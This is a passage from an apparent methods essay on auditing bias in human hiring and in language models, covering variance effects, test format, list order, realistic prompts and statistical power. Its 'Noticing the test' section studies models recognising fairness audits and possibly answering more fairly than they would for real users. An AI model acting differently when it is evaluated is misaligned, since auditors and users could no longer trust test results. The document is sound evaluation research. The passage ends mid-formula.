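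Neumark could apply the method to Bertrand and Mullainathan's data because their résumés came in two levels of quality. Better résumés raised the callback rate from 8.5 to 10.8 percent for White names, but only from 6.2 to 6.7 percent for Black names. Using all the qualifications listed on the résumés, he estimated that the spread of hidden qualities was 15 to 37 percent larger for Black applicants. After he removed the effect of the spread, the racial gap in callbacks grew to between 5.4 and 8.6 percentage points, depending on which applicants and neighbourhood details he included.

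So the difference in spread seems to have hidden some of the discrimination rather than created it, but the evidence for this is weak. The difference was not statistically significant, and the correction raised the standard error of the racial gap (a measure of its uncertainty) from about 0.6 points to about 4. The correction gives no reason to doubt that employers discriminated in 2004, but it doesn't show precisely how much.

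The method also assumes that employers value a qualification equally whoever holds it. If they think less of an honours degree when a Black applicant holds it, their weaker response to better résumés is itself discrimination, not evidence of a difference in spread. Neumark could test this assumption in part. A difference in spread should weaken the effects of experience, honours and special skills by the same ratio, and the data were consistent with that. In simulations where he deliberately broke the assumption, the method still found no discrimination when there was none, and when there was some it got the direction right but exaggerated the amount. He adds that these results are less clear-cut when the threshold is different.

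### Ten studies reanalysed

Most correspondence studies use applicants of a single quality, which rules out the correction. In *Do Field Experiments on Labor and Housing Markets Overstate Discrimination?* (2019), Neumark and Rich found ten studies with enough variation, six of hiring and four of rental housing. All had originally found discrimination. These are some of the results, in percentage points:

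| Group and country | Original gap | Corrected gap | Ratio of spreads | Still significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish job applicants, Belgium | −8.2 | +4.4 | 0.49 | No |
| Middle Eastern job applicants, Sweden | −9.5 | −10.2 | 1.03 | Yes |
| Chinese job applicants, Canada | −5.3 | −13.1 | 1.46 | Yes |
| Pakistani job applicants, Canada | −7.3 | −7.6 | 0.97 | No |
| Malay job applicants, Malaysia | −15.2 | +24.4 | 0.11 | Yes, reversed |
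| Black renters, United States | −9.0 | −9.2 | 1.08 | Yes |

All seven housing estimates still showed discrimination after the correction, but only 6 of the 13 hiring estimates did. Neumark and Rich suggest that a landlord may care about little besides a tenant's ability to pay, which an inquiry can convey quite well. An employer has to guess at much more, so beliefs about hidden qualities influence the decision more.

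The count of 6 out of 13 makes the hiring evidence look weaker than it is. The estimate for Pakistani applicants in Canada barely changed, but its standard error rose from 0.9 to 7.8 points, so it was no longer distinguishable from zero after the correction. The reversal in Malaysia holds only if employers believed that Chinese graduates varied nine times as much as Malay graduates, which is implausible. The Belgian study is a better example of the problem Heckman and Siegelman described, because the spreads clearly differed and the evidence of discrimination disappeared when Neumark and Rich accounted for that difference.

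Rejecting someone because of beliefs about how much their group varies is a form of statistical discrimination, and the person rejected might still call it discrimination. Neumark sets it aside because he knows of no legal authority that treats it as discriminatory and he thinks the study's design creates it. A researcher sends applicants who are all about equally qualified, while real applicants range widely, so a group that loses among strong candidates gains among weak ones. But those gains and losses cancel only if real applicants fall about evenly on both sides of the threshold, which they would not in a job market where nearly everyone gets rejected.

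### When a model judges applicants

A language model that screens résumés could make the same kind of inference as an employer. The survey *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (2025) gives some reason to expect this, because it reports that models describe people from subordinate racial groups more uniformly than people from dominant ones. If a model also treated the abilities of people from subordinate groups as less varied, it would reject more of them when candidates were weak and accept more of them when candidates were strong. However, a model that writes similar stories about a group's members may not treat their job performance as similar, so this possibility still needs to be tested.

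Two models that assess candidates identically could show opposite racial gaps if one passes most candidates and the other passes few. An audit with yes-or-no answers should therefore report the model's overall pass rate and include candidates of clearly different quality.

Asking a model for a score instead of a pass-or-fail decision removes the threshold. In *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash rate 172,800 combinations of a freelance developer and a project on a ten-point scale. Too little experience lowered the score by 2.25 points. Compared with a European man's name, a woman's name or an Arabic man's name changed the score by an average of 0.002 points or less.

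The same study casts some doubt on Neumark's assumption. The penalty for too little experience was about 3 percent smaller for developers with Arabic names than for others, while the penalty for having five completed projects but no badge from the platform was about 13 percent larger. So qualifications did not have the same effect in each group. The differences were small, but a researcher who corrected a yes-or-no audit of this model would be relying on an assumption that isn't quite true.

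A threshold can also be applied after scoring, for instance if a website shows clients only the developers who scored above 7. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), a study of how models rate résumés from different ethnic groups, reports each group's average score and how often its members got the top score. The second figure shows how often each group's members would reach a shortlist of only top scorers.

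### When a cue makes the output more variable

In a test of code, the spread need not come from the model's beliefs about anyone. The programs themselves may vary more with one cue than with another. Suppose a model writes programs for a school and a casino, and both sets take 5 seconds to run on average. The school's running times have a spread of 1 second and the casino's a spread of 1.5. A program passes if it finishes within a time limit. The last column of this table shows a different case, in which the casino's programs are no more variable than the school's but half a second slower:

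| Time limit | School | Casino, more variable | Casino, slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 2.3% | 9.1% | 0.6% |
| 4 seconds | 15.9% | 25.2% | 6.7% |
| 5 seconds | 50.0% | 50.0% | 30.9% |
| 6 seconds | 84.1% | 74.8% | 69.1% |
| 7 seconds | 97.7% | 90.9% | 93.3% |

With a 6-second limit, the model seems to do worse work for the casino than for the school, whether the casino's programs are slower or only more variable. With a 4-second limit, the more variable programs seem better than the school's. Greater variation raises pass rates that are below 50 percent and lowers those above it, while slower programs pass less often at every limit.

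A larger spread in security could in principle explain CrowdStrike's result for Tibet, where the share of vulnerable programs rose from 19 to 27.2 percent. If security follows a bell curve, a spread about 45 percent larger would produce that rise with no change in the average. In Kroiz and Singh's attempt to repeat the finding, 85 percent of programs were vulnerable to begin with, and the same increase in spread would have lowered the rate to about 76 percent. CrowdStrike could check this explanation by comparing the average scores from its judge model.

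A model's output can vary between runs even when its instructions stay the same. *WatchPoint* (2026) compared two identical runs of a coding model at temperature zero, and 11.5 percent of 980 tasks passed in one run and failed in the other. In *Reasoning effort, not tool access, buys first-try reliability in agentic code generation* (2026), seven runs of Claude Opus 4.6 with the same instructions produced programs of between about 790 and 1,320 lines. More reasoning effort narrowed the differences between runs, which suggests one way a cue might affect the output. If a model reasoned less about a casino's request, its programs might become less consistent.

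Neither study varied who the code was for. The closest evidence on the effect of such a cue comes from a study of dialect. In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) gave nine models reasoning problems in standard American English and in African American Vernacular English. The dialect made the models' predictions of the next piece of text less certain and lowered accuracy by 3.09 percentage points. Random typing errors and similar damage to the text made the predictions almost as uncertain but lowered accuracy by at most 1.23 points. So uncertainty alone probably doesn't explain the loss of accuracy, and the dialect seems to have lowered average quality too.

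The effect of spread on a whole set of coding tasks may also be modest. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) ran 16 models five times on each of 99 problems and found that a model's chance of solving a given problem tends to be close to 0 or 100 percent. On such problems the output is far from the threshold, so a somewhat larger spread would rarely change the result. A gap caused by spread should be concentrated in the few problems that a model solves only some of the time.

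### Measuring more than a pass rate

The simplest remedy is to compare graded results, such as running time, the number of security flaws or the share of tests passed. In the example, the school programs and the more variable casino programs have the same average running time, so comparing averages correctly shows no difference in speed. However, a graded scale must leave room for results to vary in both directions. If most programs already pass nearly all their tests, extra variation can lower the average share passed but hardly raise it, so the averages can again differ when average quality does not.

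Grading also introduces variation, because a judge model may not give the same program the same score twice. *When Coding Agents Outpace Review* (2026) separated this from variation in the code. A coding model carried out 43 tasks three times each, and its scores on a task had an average standard deviation of 8.77 points. When a judge model graded one set of programs three times, the figure was 2.36, so most of the variation in that study came from the code. An audit could make the same comparison for each cue to check that a larger spread in scores isn't just the result of less consistent grading.

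Researchers can also use tasks of varied difficulty. If the casino's programs do worse than the other customer's on easy tasks and better on hard ones, and the switch comes at a pass rate of around 50 percent, the likely cause is a larger spread in quality. If they do worse at every level of difficulty, average quality has probably fallen. Researchers can also apply Neumark's correction to these results, using task difficulty in place of the applicant's qualifications. They must then assume that a harder task lowers quality equally for both customers.

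Neumark had to infer the spread from callbacks, but an auditor of a coding model can send the same request many times and measure how much the programs vary. The auditor can then compare the whole distribution of results for each cue, including the worst ones. In the example, the average times are equal, but the slowest tenth of programs take more than 6.3 seconds for the school and more than 6.9 seconds for the casino.

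### When variability is itself a harm

If the casino's software really must respond within 6 seconds, about 25 percent of its programs are useless to it, compared with 16 percent of the school's. The casino therefore gets worse service, even though the average running times are equal. The gap would be misleading only if the researcher described the casino's code as slower on average, or had chosen a stricter limit than the casino needs.

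How much variability matters also depends on whether the user can try again. Coding studies often report pass@k, which *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) explains as the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. *When Coding Agents Outpace Review* also counts how often all k attempts succeed. Suppose that with one cue a model always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest, while with another it solves every task half the time. Both pass rates are 50 percent. If the model makes three attempts at each task, the first cue scores 50 percent on both measures. With the second cue, at least one attempt succeeds on 87.5 percent of tasks, but all three succeed on only 12.5 percent. The second cue is therefore better for a programmer who can test each attempt, while the first is better for a company that needs the same request to work every day.

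Variability is most harmful when good results can't make up for bad ones. If a model recommends twice the correct dose of a medicine to one patient and none to the next, the average dose is right, but both patients are in danger. Similarly, giving one customer an unusually secure program doesn't help another customer whose program let an attacker in.

Too little variation can be a fault in some tasks, such as writing stories. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) describes research showing that models write more predictable text about minority identities, which makes the people in it seem alike. In an audit of stories, a smaller spread for one group would therefore count as worse work, whereas in an audit of code or medical advice, a larger spread usually would.

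## How the form of the test changes the result

Two audits from 2024 reached different conclusions about how language models treat job applicants. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) started with 801 real applications for teaching jobs in Texas. They made eight versions of each, one for every combination of four races and two sexes, and had eight models rate them from 1 to 5. The models generally rated women slightly higher than men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants slightly higher than White ones.

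*Do Large Language Models Discriminate in Hiring Decisions* (An, Acquaye and colleagues, 2024) instead had five models write e-mails telling applicants whether they had got a job. The prompt gave the applicant's first name but not the outcome, so the model had to choose whether to accept or reject them. Depending on the model, acceptance rates for the best- and worst-treated groups differed by 1.6 to 3.8 percentage points. The models often favoured White applicants over Hispanic ones, and Hispanic men had the lowest rate in three of the five models. But Black women were accepted more often than average in three models.

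Changing a few words in the prompt could reverse which group the model favored. When An and colleagues left out the applicant's qualifications, Llama 2 13B accepted 34.8 percent of Black women and 30.6 percent of White men. When they called the applicant "somewhat qualified", it accepted 33.1 percent of Black women and 37.1 percent of White men.

These models are now obsolete, and newer ones may behave differently. In the yes-or-no hiring test by Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured White names, and it favoured men by 1.92 points. Of the 12 newer models they tested for gender bias, 10 favoured women, by 0.18 to 5.80 points. Of the 13 newer models they tested for racial bias, nine favoured Black names, or seven after a correction for testing many models. They suggest that developers' later training methods caused the reversal.

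The age of the models can't fully explain the disagreement. Gao and colleagues had only one model from 2023, and Gaebler and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 rated women and minority applicants higher. So GPT-3.5, possibly in different versions, favoured minority applicants when it gave ratings and White applicants when it answered yes or no.

### Rating one request or ranking several

*FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) tested whether the form of the question could produce contradictory results. An earlier audit by Nghiem and colleagues had suggested that it might. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B favored women when choosing among several job candidates, but suggested lower salaries for women when given one candidate at a time. That comparison changed both the question and the number of candidates, so it couldn't show which change mattered.

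Lukk wrote appeals for help with rent, medical bills or education, modelled on real crowdfunding campaigns, and put names from four racial groups on them. Fourteen models rated single appeals from 1 to 5, ranked the appeals in bundles of two to five, and divided $10,000 among the appeals in a bundle. In what Lukk calls a transparent bundle, the appeals differed only in the names. In a disguised bundle, the stories also differed, so that a reader of the prompt could not easily tell it was a test of bias.

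In the rating task, Black claimants scored 0.09 points higher than White ones, Hispanic claimants 0.06 higher and Asian claimants 0.05 higher. In the ranking task, Asian claimants placed 0.067 positions below White ones, or about one place lower in every 15 rankings. Hispanic claimants placed 0.044 positions lower, which could be chance, and Black claimants did about as well as White ones. So the gap clearly reversed only for Asian claimants, and it was tiny in both tasks.

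When the models divided money in transparent bundles, nearly all gave everyone the same amount. The main exception was Grok 4.20, which did so in about a third of the bundles that varied race. In disguised bundles that varied race, the typical model divided the money equally only 2 percent of the time, and the average gap between White claimants and the other groups was $121, up from $36 in the transparent bundles. These averages ignore which group got more, so random variation can't cancel out, and some of the increase may come from comparing different stories.

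The reason someone needed money affected how much Lukk's models gave much more than the person's name did. For instance, people who had lost a job through no fault of their own got more than people who had quit. On average, claimants got $469 more when the cause was external than when they had chosen it.

### Repeating the comparison with current models

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether Lukk's reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They divided 40,726 requests among Qwen3.5, Kimi K3, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They used 40 names and, for each field, 12 applications from the materials of Morla and colleagues. The models rated each application from 1 to 5, answered yes or no, or ranked four applications with ties allowed.

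For the disguised rankings, the researchers combined applications of four levels of quality. A stronger applicant should rank higher whatever their name, so each race had to appear equally often at each level and in each place on the list. This small example shows how four bundles can achieve that:

| Bundle | Listed first | Listed second | Listed third | Listed fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | White, weak | Black, fair | Hispanic, good | Asian, strong |
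| 2 | Black, good | White, strong | Asian, weak | Hispanic, fair |
| 3 | Hispanic, strong | Asian, good | White, fair | Black, weak |
| 4 | Asian, fair | Hispanic, weak | Black, strong | White, good |

In bundle 1, the Asian applicant should come first because that applicant has the strongest application. Across all four bundles, each race has one application of each quality and appears once in each position, so if names don't affect the model's rankings, the four races will have the same average rank.

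Vohra and Ravikiran planned 36 comparisons. For each of three fields and three kinds of question, they compared Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants with White ones, and women with men. None of the comparisons showed a statistically significant gap after correction for the number of comparisons. In the yes-or-no hiring task, the models shortlisted 56 percent of applicants, and the rates for Black and White names differed by 0.2 percentage points. Having the models submit their decisions through a software function, as an automated hiring system might, made no detectable difference.

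The ratings still suggest a small advantage for Black names. In hiring, these names scored 0.047 points higher than White ones, about half the gap in Lukk's study. The advantage was 0.045 points in lending and only 0.003 in triage. When the researchers let two of the models reason before answering, the advantage those models gave Black names in hiring fell from 0.075 to 0.009 points. The test was exploratory, but it suggests that even a small gap may depend on a setting such as whether the model reasons first.

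Researchers who find no gap must also show that their method could have found one. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore planted gaps of known size in the triage rankings and checked whether their analysis recovered them. The analysis measured a gap of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19. It measured gaps of 0.10 and 0.05 as 0.08 and 0.03, but couldn't distinguish either from zero. The method therefore worked for large gaps but was unreliable for gaps as small as those Lukk had reported.

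The researchers then added 600 hiring bundles for each model to make the rankings more precise, which let them rule out a gap of more than 0.052 positions between Black and White names. That limit is below Lukk's ranking gap of 0.067, but Lukk found that gap for Asian claimants and found no ranking penalty for Black ones. The most precise part of the new study therefore doesn't test the reversal that Lukk observed. The rankings in lending and triage were also too imprecise to rule out a penalty as large as Lukk's.

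When Vohra and Ravikiran gave Lukk's own appeals to the five newer models, the rating advantage for Black claimants and the ranking penalty for Asian ones both reappeared, but neither was statistically distinguishable from zero. The reversal may come from something about charitable appeals, or it may depend on whether the model can give tied ranks. The evidence for a general reversal between rating and ranking is weak, but researchers shouldn't assume that a result from one task holds for the other.

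### First place on the list

Vohra and Ravikiran found that being listed first in a disguised bundle raised an applicant by 0.11 positions on average, or about one place in every nine rankings. In standardized units, the advantage was 0.094, compared with 0.049 for the largest effect of race or gender. That difference could be due to chance, so the study shows only that list position mattered about as much as any trait it tested.

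If a researcher always listed the White applicant first, the advantage of being listed first would look like racial discrimination. Rotating the order, as in the example above, prevents that. But rotating the order in a test doesn't help an applicant whom an employer happens to list last, so a company that uses a model to rank people should also vary the order and average the results.

### How applicants affect each other

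Human employers can also respond to an applicant differently because of who else applies. Phillips (2017), in *Do Comparisons of Fictional Applicants Measure Discrimination When Search Externalities Are Present?*, combined seven experiments that had sent several fictitious applications to each vacancy and randomly given some applicants better qualifications. When one applicant had better qualifications, the other fictitious applicants for the same job also got more callbacks. Their gain was on average 31 percent as large as the better-qualified applicant's own gain.

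Employers know little about each applicant, so they may use the whole group to judge whether the vacancy is attracting good people. If several applicants look weak, an employer might ignore them all and advertise elsewhere. A stronger competitor may therefore improve an applicant's chance of an interview, although one would expect the opposite.

In a matched pair, this effect can hide discrimination. Suppose a Black name lowers an applicant's own chance of a callback by 10 percentage points and the other applicant's chance by 3.1 points. If the researcher sends one White and one Black name to each employer, the measured gap is only 6.9 points, because the White applicant's chance falls too.

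Phillips (2019) couldn't usually measure how one applicant's race affects another's chances, because a matched-pair experiment always pairs a White name with a Black one. Phillips assumes that race has this effect in the same proportion as other traits, and estimates in the published version that correcting for it would increase measured discrimination by 30 percent on average. Researchers can avoid the problem by sending one application to each employer, or by choosing each applicant's race independently.

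Lahey and Beasley (2016), in *Technical Aspects of Correspondence Studies*, add that an employer who sees two similar applicants may compare them directly. They expect this to reduce measured discrimination, because direct comparison leaves less room for unconscious bias. But if an employer has very few interview places, sending extra applicants can increase the gap. An employer with a slight preference might interview both applicants when the pool is small, but will use that preference to choose between them when there aren't enough places for both.

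Audits of models can avoid these effects more easily than audits of employers, because a researcher can put each application in a separate session. Ranking brings them back, since the model reads all the applications together. They could also return if a chatbot remembers earlier conversations, so an auditor should turn memory off or use a new account for each request.

Separate requests are usually also more realistic for a test of code or advice, because each customer asks only about their own program or problem. But if an AI agent has to decide which of several customers' problems to fix first, a ranking test is closer to its real task.

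### When one group gets better applications

Matching can fail even when a researcher writes every application. Lahey and Beasley note that early studies often put different names on a few résumé templates. Such a study shows how employers treat those combinations of traits, which may not be typical. If every applicant over 50 also has a gap of several years between jobs, for example, the study can't show whether employers object to the age or the gap. Lahey and Beasley recommend having software assemble many different résumés at random.

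Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether the wording of their instructions mattered. With one new wording, the models seemed to rate Black applicants 0.32 standard deviations below White ones. But the Black and White names had mistakenly been put on different applications, and those with Black names had already scored lower under the original wording, averaging 2.96 points compared with 3.39 for those with White names.

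The mistake came from how they assigned the names. Suppose a researcher pairs 12 applications with 40 names in order, starting each list again when it ends. The first application gets names 1, 13, 25 and 37, then 9, 21 and so on, so it only gets every fourth name. If the list of names also repeats in the order White, Black, Hispanic, Asian, the first application always gets a White name, though the design looks varied because the application has many names.

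When Vohra and Ravikiran compared the effect of the new wording on the same applications, the gap shrank from −0.32 to −0.01. They again found almost no gap when they repeated the test with an equal number of names from each group on every application, so the new wording had made no measurable difference.

The same mistake could easily occur in a coding audit. If the school's tasks happen to be easier than the casino's, the model will seem to write better code for schools. The simplest protection is to pair every task with every customer. If that is impractical, the researcher should run the tasks with no customer named in the prompt and check that each customer's set is equally difficult.

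### Noticing the test

People can treat a fictitious applicant differently if they suspect a test. *Discrimination against queer-perceived women*, published in Contexts, explains that two résumés identical except for the name and one line would have made employers suspicious. Balfe, Button and colleagues (2021) show in *Infrequent Identity Signals and Detection Risks in Audit Correspondence Studies* that people may also notice that they are being studied when they get more than one message from members of an uncommon minority group. As a result, the study's estimates of discrimination were too low.

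Language models, like people, can sometimes notice that they are being audited, which is called audit recognition. It matters if the model then gives fairer answers than it would give to real users. Lukk suggests this as one explanation for why models divided money equally in transparent bundles. Another is that the models learned from similar bias tests to treat such cases equally, without working out the purpose of the request. Lukk also considers a simpler explanation, that equal shares are correct for people with identical needs.

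To measure recognition, Vohra and Ravikiran showed each model one of its own earlier requests in a new session and asked what the request was for. They first offered five answers, including "a test of fairness or demographic bias". Later they asked the models to answer in their own words. They did this for four kinds of bundle, including one that varied only hobbies or neighbourhoods, and a placebo in which the quality varied but all the names came from the same race and gender:

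| The four applications | Models gave all four the same rank | Called a fairness test, multiple choice | Called a fairness or bias test, own words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical, with names from four races | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Identical, with different hobbies or neighbourhoods | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Different quality, with names from four races | 0% | 70% | 2% |
| Different quality, with names from one group | 0% | 74% | 5% |

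The models also chose "a test of fairness" for 74 percent of the placebo bundles, which didn't compare races or genders, so the 70 percent figure doesn't mean that they usually recognized the disguised test. Offering that answer apparently led many models to choose it. The 2 percent figure may be too low, because a keyword search of the free answers would have missed any suspicion that a model worded differently or left out.

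Results also varied by model. With multiple choice, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K3 called every disguised bundle a fairness test, while Qwen3.5 did so for 33 percent. For single applications, the figure ranged from 10 percent for Claude Sonnet 5 to 96 percent for Gemini. When the models described single applications in their own words, none mentioned a fairness test.

In the table, the models gave equal ranks to otherwise identical people with different hobbies just as often as to people of different races. This also weakens the argument that models hide their racial preferences when they notice a test. Lukk had argued that equal treatment was specific to race and gender, because the models rarely divided money equally when the cause of someone's need varied. The hobby test is a better comparison because many people would accept the cause of need, but not a hobby, as a reason to give someone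 more or less.

The models may have tied the applicants because they noticed a test, or because the applications were equally good and the instructions allowed ties. The evidence doesn't settle which, because the models also called the hobby bundles fairness tests. Asking the models about a request afterwards also can't show what affected their original answer.

An auditor can make the test less obvious by sending the two requests of a matched pair separately, so that the model can't compare them. An unusual cue could still give the test away. A request to sort dates for a company that promotes Falun Gong may look strange by itself, much as an uncommon applicant may stand out to an employer. Putting the company's name in a project file, where such a name would normally appear, would make the request more natural.

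### Adding the details of a real job

A test can also miss a gap because its prompts are too simple. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) first gave models résumés with short instructions that included a warning against discrimination. Interview rates for Black and White applicants were nearly equal. They then kept the warning but added the employer's name, its location and a description of its culture from its public careers page.

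With these details from Meta, Mistral Small 24B's gap grew from 2 percentage points to 11 points in favour of Black applicants. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Across all models and settings, average gaps reached 12 points and always favoured Black applicants over White ones and women over men.

The racial gap in the Meta test disappeared when the three commercial models had to explain their reasoning before deciding, but it returned when Karvonen and Marks told the models to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the applicant's race or gender changed, but its explanations never mentioned either.

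The gap is also harder to interpret when the models may accept only the top 10 percent, because it could then reflect a difference in the spread of ratings rather than in their average.

Karvonen and Marks suspected that Meta's statements about diversity had caused the gap, but the gap stayed about the same when they removed those statements and kept the rest of the company description. Other wording seems to matter. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that some models favoured non-White candidates when job advertisements used inclusive language, while language about cultural fit put those candidates at a disadvantage. That study stated each candidate's race openly, so the result may not hold when only names suggest race.

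Changing the context doesn't always change the result. Gaebler and colleagues replaced their racially diverse Texas school district with a mostly White one in West Virginia, and GPT-3.5 still rated minority applicants slightly higher. But even the role a researcher gives a model can matter. Keita and colleagues gave models 300 résumés whose male and female versions differed only in name, title and pronouns. When acting as an ordinary recruiter, three of four models estimated higher salaries for men, but only one did so when acting as a senior human resources expert.

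These results limit what Vohra and Ravikiran's study can show about real hiring. Vohra and Ravikiran used short instructions with no company description, and Karvonen and Marks also found almost no bias under those conditions. The newer models may be fairer, or they may show bias when the prompt contains more detail. Running both kinds of prompt on the same current models would help distinguish these explanations.

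Most of the coding audits described earlier also used short prompts. A real coding assistant may have pages of instructions, existing files and coding rules. An auditor can include all of this in both requests of a matched pair and still change only the customer's name, so the test can become more realistic without losing control. Choosing which real setting to copy is harder. A company testing its own assistant can use its actual instructions and files, while an outside auditor would have to try several typical settings and report the quality gap in each.

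## Noise, sample size and statistical power

An auditor who tries several settings, names and tasks has to divide the requests among them, so each comparison rests on fewer outputs. CrowdStrike, for example, had only 250 programs for each version of its system prompt. Whether 250 is enough depends on the size of the gap the auditor wants to be able to detect.

### How many outputs a test needs

A test can show a gap that is due only to chance, or miss a real one. To limit the first risk, researchers usually call a gap statistically significant only if its p-value is below 0.05. The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one. The second risk depends on the test's power, the probability that it will detect a true gap of a given size. Most researchers aim for 80 percent power. A design's minimum detectable effect is the smallest true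 gap it would detect with that probability.

To compare two rates, p₁ and p₂, with 80 percent power, a researcher needs about this many independent outputs for each prompt:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.85 in the formula is (1.96 + 0.842)². A gap is significant when it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, and adding 0.842 gives the test an 80 percent chance of reaching that threshold. The part in square brackets measures random variation, which is greatest when the rates are near 50 percent. Because the formula divides by the square of the gap, finding a gap half as large takes roughly four times as many outputs.

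For CrowdStrike's rates of 19 and 27.2 percent, the bracket comes to 0.352 and the squared gap to 0.0067, so n is about 410. The same formula gives the power of smaller and larger tests:

| Programs per prompt | Minimum detectable effect, starting from 19% | Power to find a rise from 19% to 27.2% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17.4 points | 28% |
| 250 | 10.7 points | 59% |
| 410 | 8.2 points | 80% |
| 1,000 | 5.1 points | 99% |

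CrowdStrike's Tibet result, based on 250 programs per prompt, has a p-value of about 0.03. That would be fair evidence if the company had tested only one phrase, but it compared 120 altered prompts with the plain one. Even if none of the phrases had any effect, about six of those comparisons would have a p-value below 0.05. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides 0.05 by the number of comparisons, which lowers the threshold to about 0.0004, far below the Tibet result's p-value. CrowdStrike would have needed about 1,000 programs per prompt for 80 percent power at that threshold.

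A replication with 100 programs per prompt, the size of Kroiz and Singh's first experiment, would detect a true gap of 8.2 points only 28 percent of the time, so a null result is likely even if the effect is real. A significant result would overstate the true gap by a wide margin, because the observed gap would have to be nearly 12 points to reach significance.

Separating the effect of mentioning Tibet from the effect of mentioning the control system takes even more data. Detecting a difference between rates of 22.8 and 27.2 percent with 80 percent power requires about 1,500 programs per prompt.

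### Pairing the outputs by task

These calculations treat the programs for the two prompts as unrelated groups. If the researcher gives the model the same tasks with both prompts, each task yields a pair of programs, and differences in difficulty between tasks matter less. Suppose a model writes one program per prompt for each of 250 tasks, with these invented results:

| | Vulnerable with "based in Tibet" | Secure with "based in Tibet" |
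|---|---|---|
| **Vulnerable with the plain prompt** | 33 | 15 |
| **Secure with the plain prompt** | 35 | 167 |

The plain prompt produced 48 vulnerable programs and the Tibet prompt 68. In 200 pairs, both programs were vulnerable or both were secure, so these pairs don't favour either prompt. In the other 50, called discordant pairs, only one program was vulnerable, the Tibet prompt's in 35 and the plain prompt's in 15. If the phrase made no difference, a discordant pair would be equally likely to go either way. Fifty fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as 35 to 15 about 0.7 percent of the time, which is the p-value from McNemar's test. A test that ignored the pairing would give a p-value of about 0.03 for the same programs.

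The advantage of pairing depends on how often the two programs agree. With 55 and 35 discordant pairs instead of 35 and 15, the gap between the prompts would still be 20 programs, but McNemar's test would give a p-value between 0.04 and 0.05. For 80 percent power, the number of pairs needed is roughly 7.85 × D / d², where D is the share of discordant pairs and d is the gap. To detect the 8.2-point gap, a researcher would need about 230 pairs if 20 percent were discordant and about 420 if 36 percent were. Pairing has no advantage in the second case, because at these success rates 36 percent of pairs would be discordant even if the task had no influence on the result.

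Human audits involve the same choice. A matched design sends both applicants to the same employer, while an unmatched design sends each employer only one applicant. In a chapter of Gaddis's handbook *Audit Studies* (2018), Vuolo, Uggen and Lageson list 21 audits from sociology and criminal justice. Nine of the ten published before 2015 used matched designs, compared with seven of the eleven published from 2015 on.

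Vuolo and colleagues earlier advised researchers to use a matched design when they expect employers to treat both applicants alike more than half the time. In the chapter they qualify this rule, because an unmatched design can need fewer applications even when agreement is above one half. When callbacks are rare, most employers call neither applicant, so agreement is common. In the Tibet example, the two programs would agree 64 percent of the time by chance, so matching helps only if they agree more often than that.

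Vuolo and colleagues add that a matched design gets two results from each employer, which helps when there are few employers to test but raises the risk of detection. An auditor of a model can reuse a task without a drawback. Pairing by task should help a good deal with code, because models tend to solve a given coding problem either nearly always or almost never.

### Many outputs from few tasks

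The formulas assume that every output, or every pair, is independent of the others. Repeated answers to one task violate this assumption because they share whatever is unusual about that task. Statisticians call a group of related observations like this a cluster.

Suppose a researcher has only ten tasks and runs each one 25 times with each prompt, which again gives 250 programs per prompt. Suppose also that the totals are again 48 and 68 vulnerable programs. The phrase "based in Tibet" makes no difference on eight of the tasks. On each of the other two, the number of vulnerable programs rises from 5 to 15 out of 25.

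An ordinary test comparing 48 vulnerable programs with 68 gives a p-value of about 0.03. To allow for clustering, the researcher can calculate the gap for each task, which gives eight gaps of zero and two of 40 points. The average gap is still 8 points, but its standard error, calculated from the ten task gaps, is 5.3 points, and the p-value rises to about 0.17. The researcher has good evidence that the model does worse on those two tasks, but weak evidence that it would do worse on tasks in general. If the number of vulnerable programs had instead risen from about 5 to 7 on every task, the totals would be much the same, but the evidence for a general effect would be far stronger.

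CrowdStrike's 250 programs per prompt came from 50 tasks run five times each, and Kroiz and Singh's 100 came from 20 tasks, so the programs in each study weren't all independent. A p-value of 0.03 for CrowdStrike's result would be valid only if they were. Pairing the programs by task might give a smaller or larger p-value, depending on how consistent the effect was across tasks. CrowdStrike would have to publish its results by task to settle this.

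A researcher who sends 1,000 prompts under the name Emily and 1,000 under the name Lakisha learns a lot about those two names, but has tested only one name from each racial group. If the model responds oddly to "Emily" for some reason unrelated to race, more prompts will measure that oddity more precisely but won't remove it.

### When nothing has changed

A model's noise floor is how often its answer changes when the request stays the same. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues measured it in *Instability Floors* (2026) for AI agents that took fictional patients from triage to final paperwork. The researchers ran 16 cases ten times each without changing anything, and compared every pair of runs on six yes-or-no decisions.

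The main model's decisions differed in 8.7 percent of comparisons. The rate was 2.2 percent for moving a patient to intensive care and 17.9 percent for advising caution with a controlled substance, a decision for which the researchers had given no criteria. Across six models, the average rate for all decisions ranged from 2.5 to 23.7 percent. An auditor therefore can't assume that a noise floor measured for one model or decision applies to another.

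Many audits report a flip rate, which is how often the answer changes when the cue does. If the cue has no effect, the expected flip rate equals the noise floor. But Bellibatlu and colleagues show that a real effect raises it very little:

Expected flip rate = average of the noise floors with the two cues + δ²

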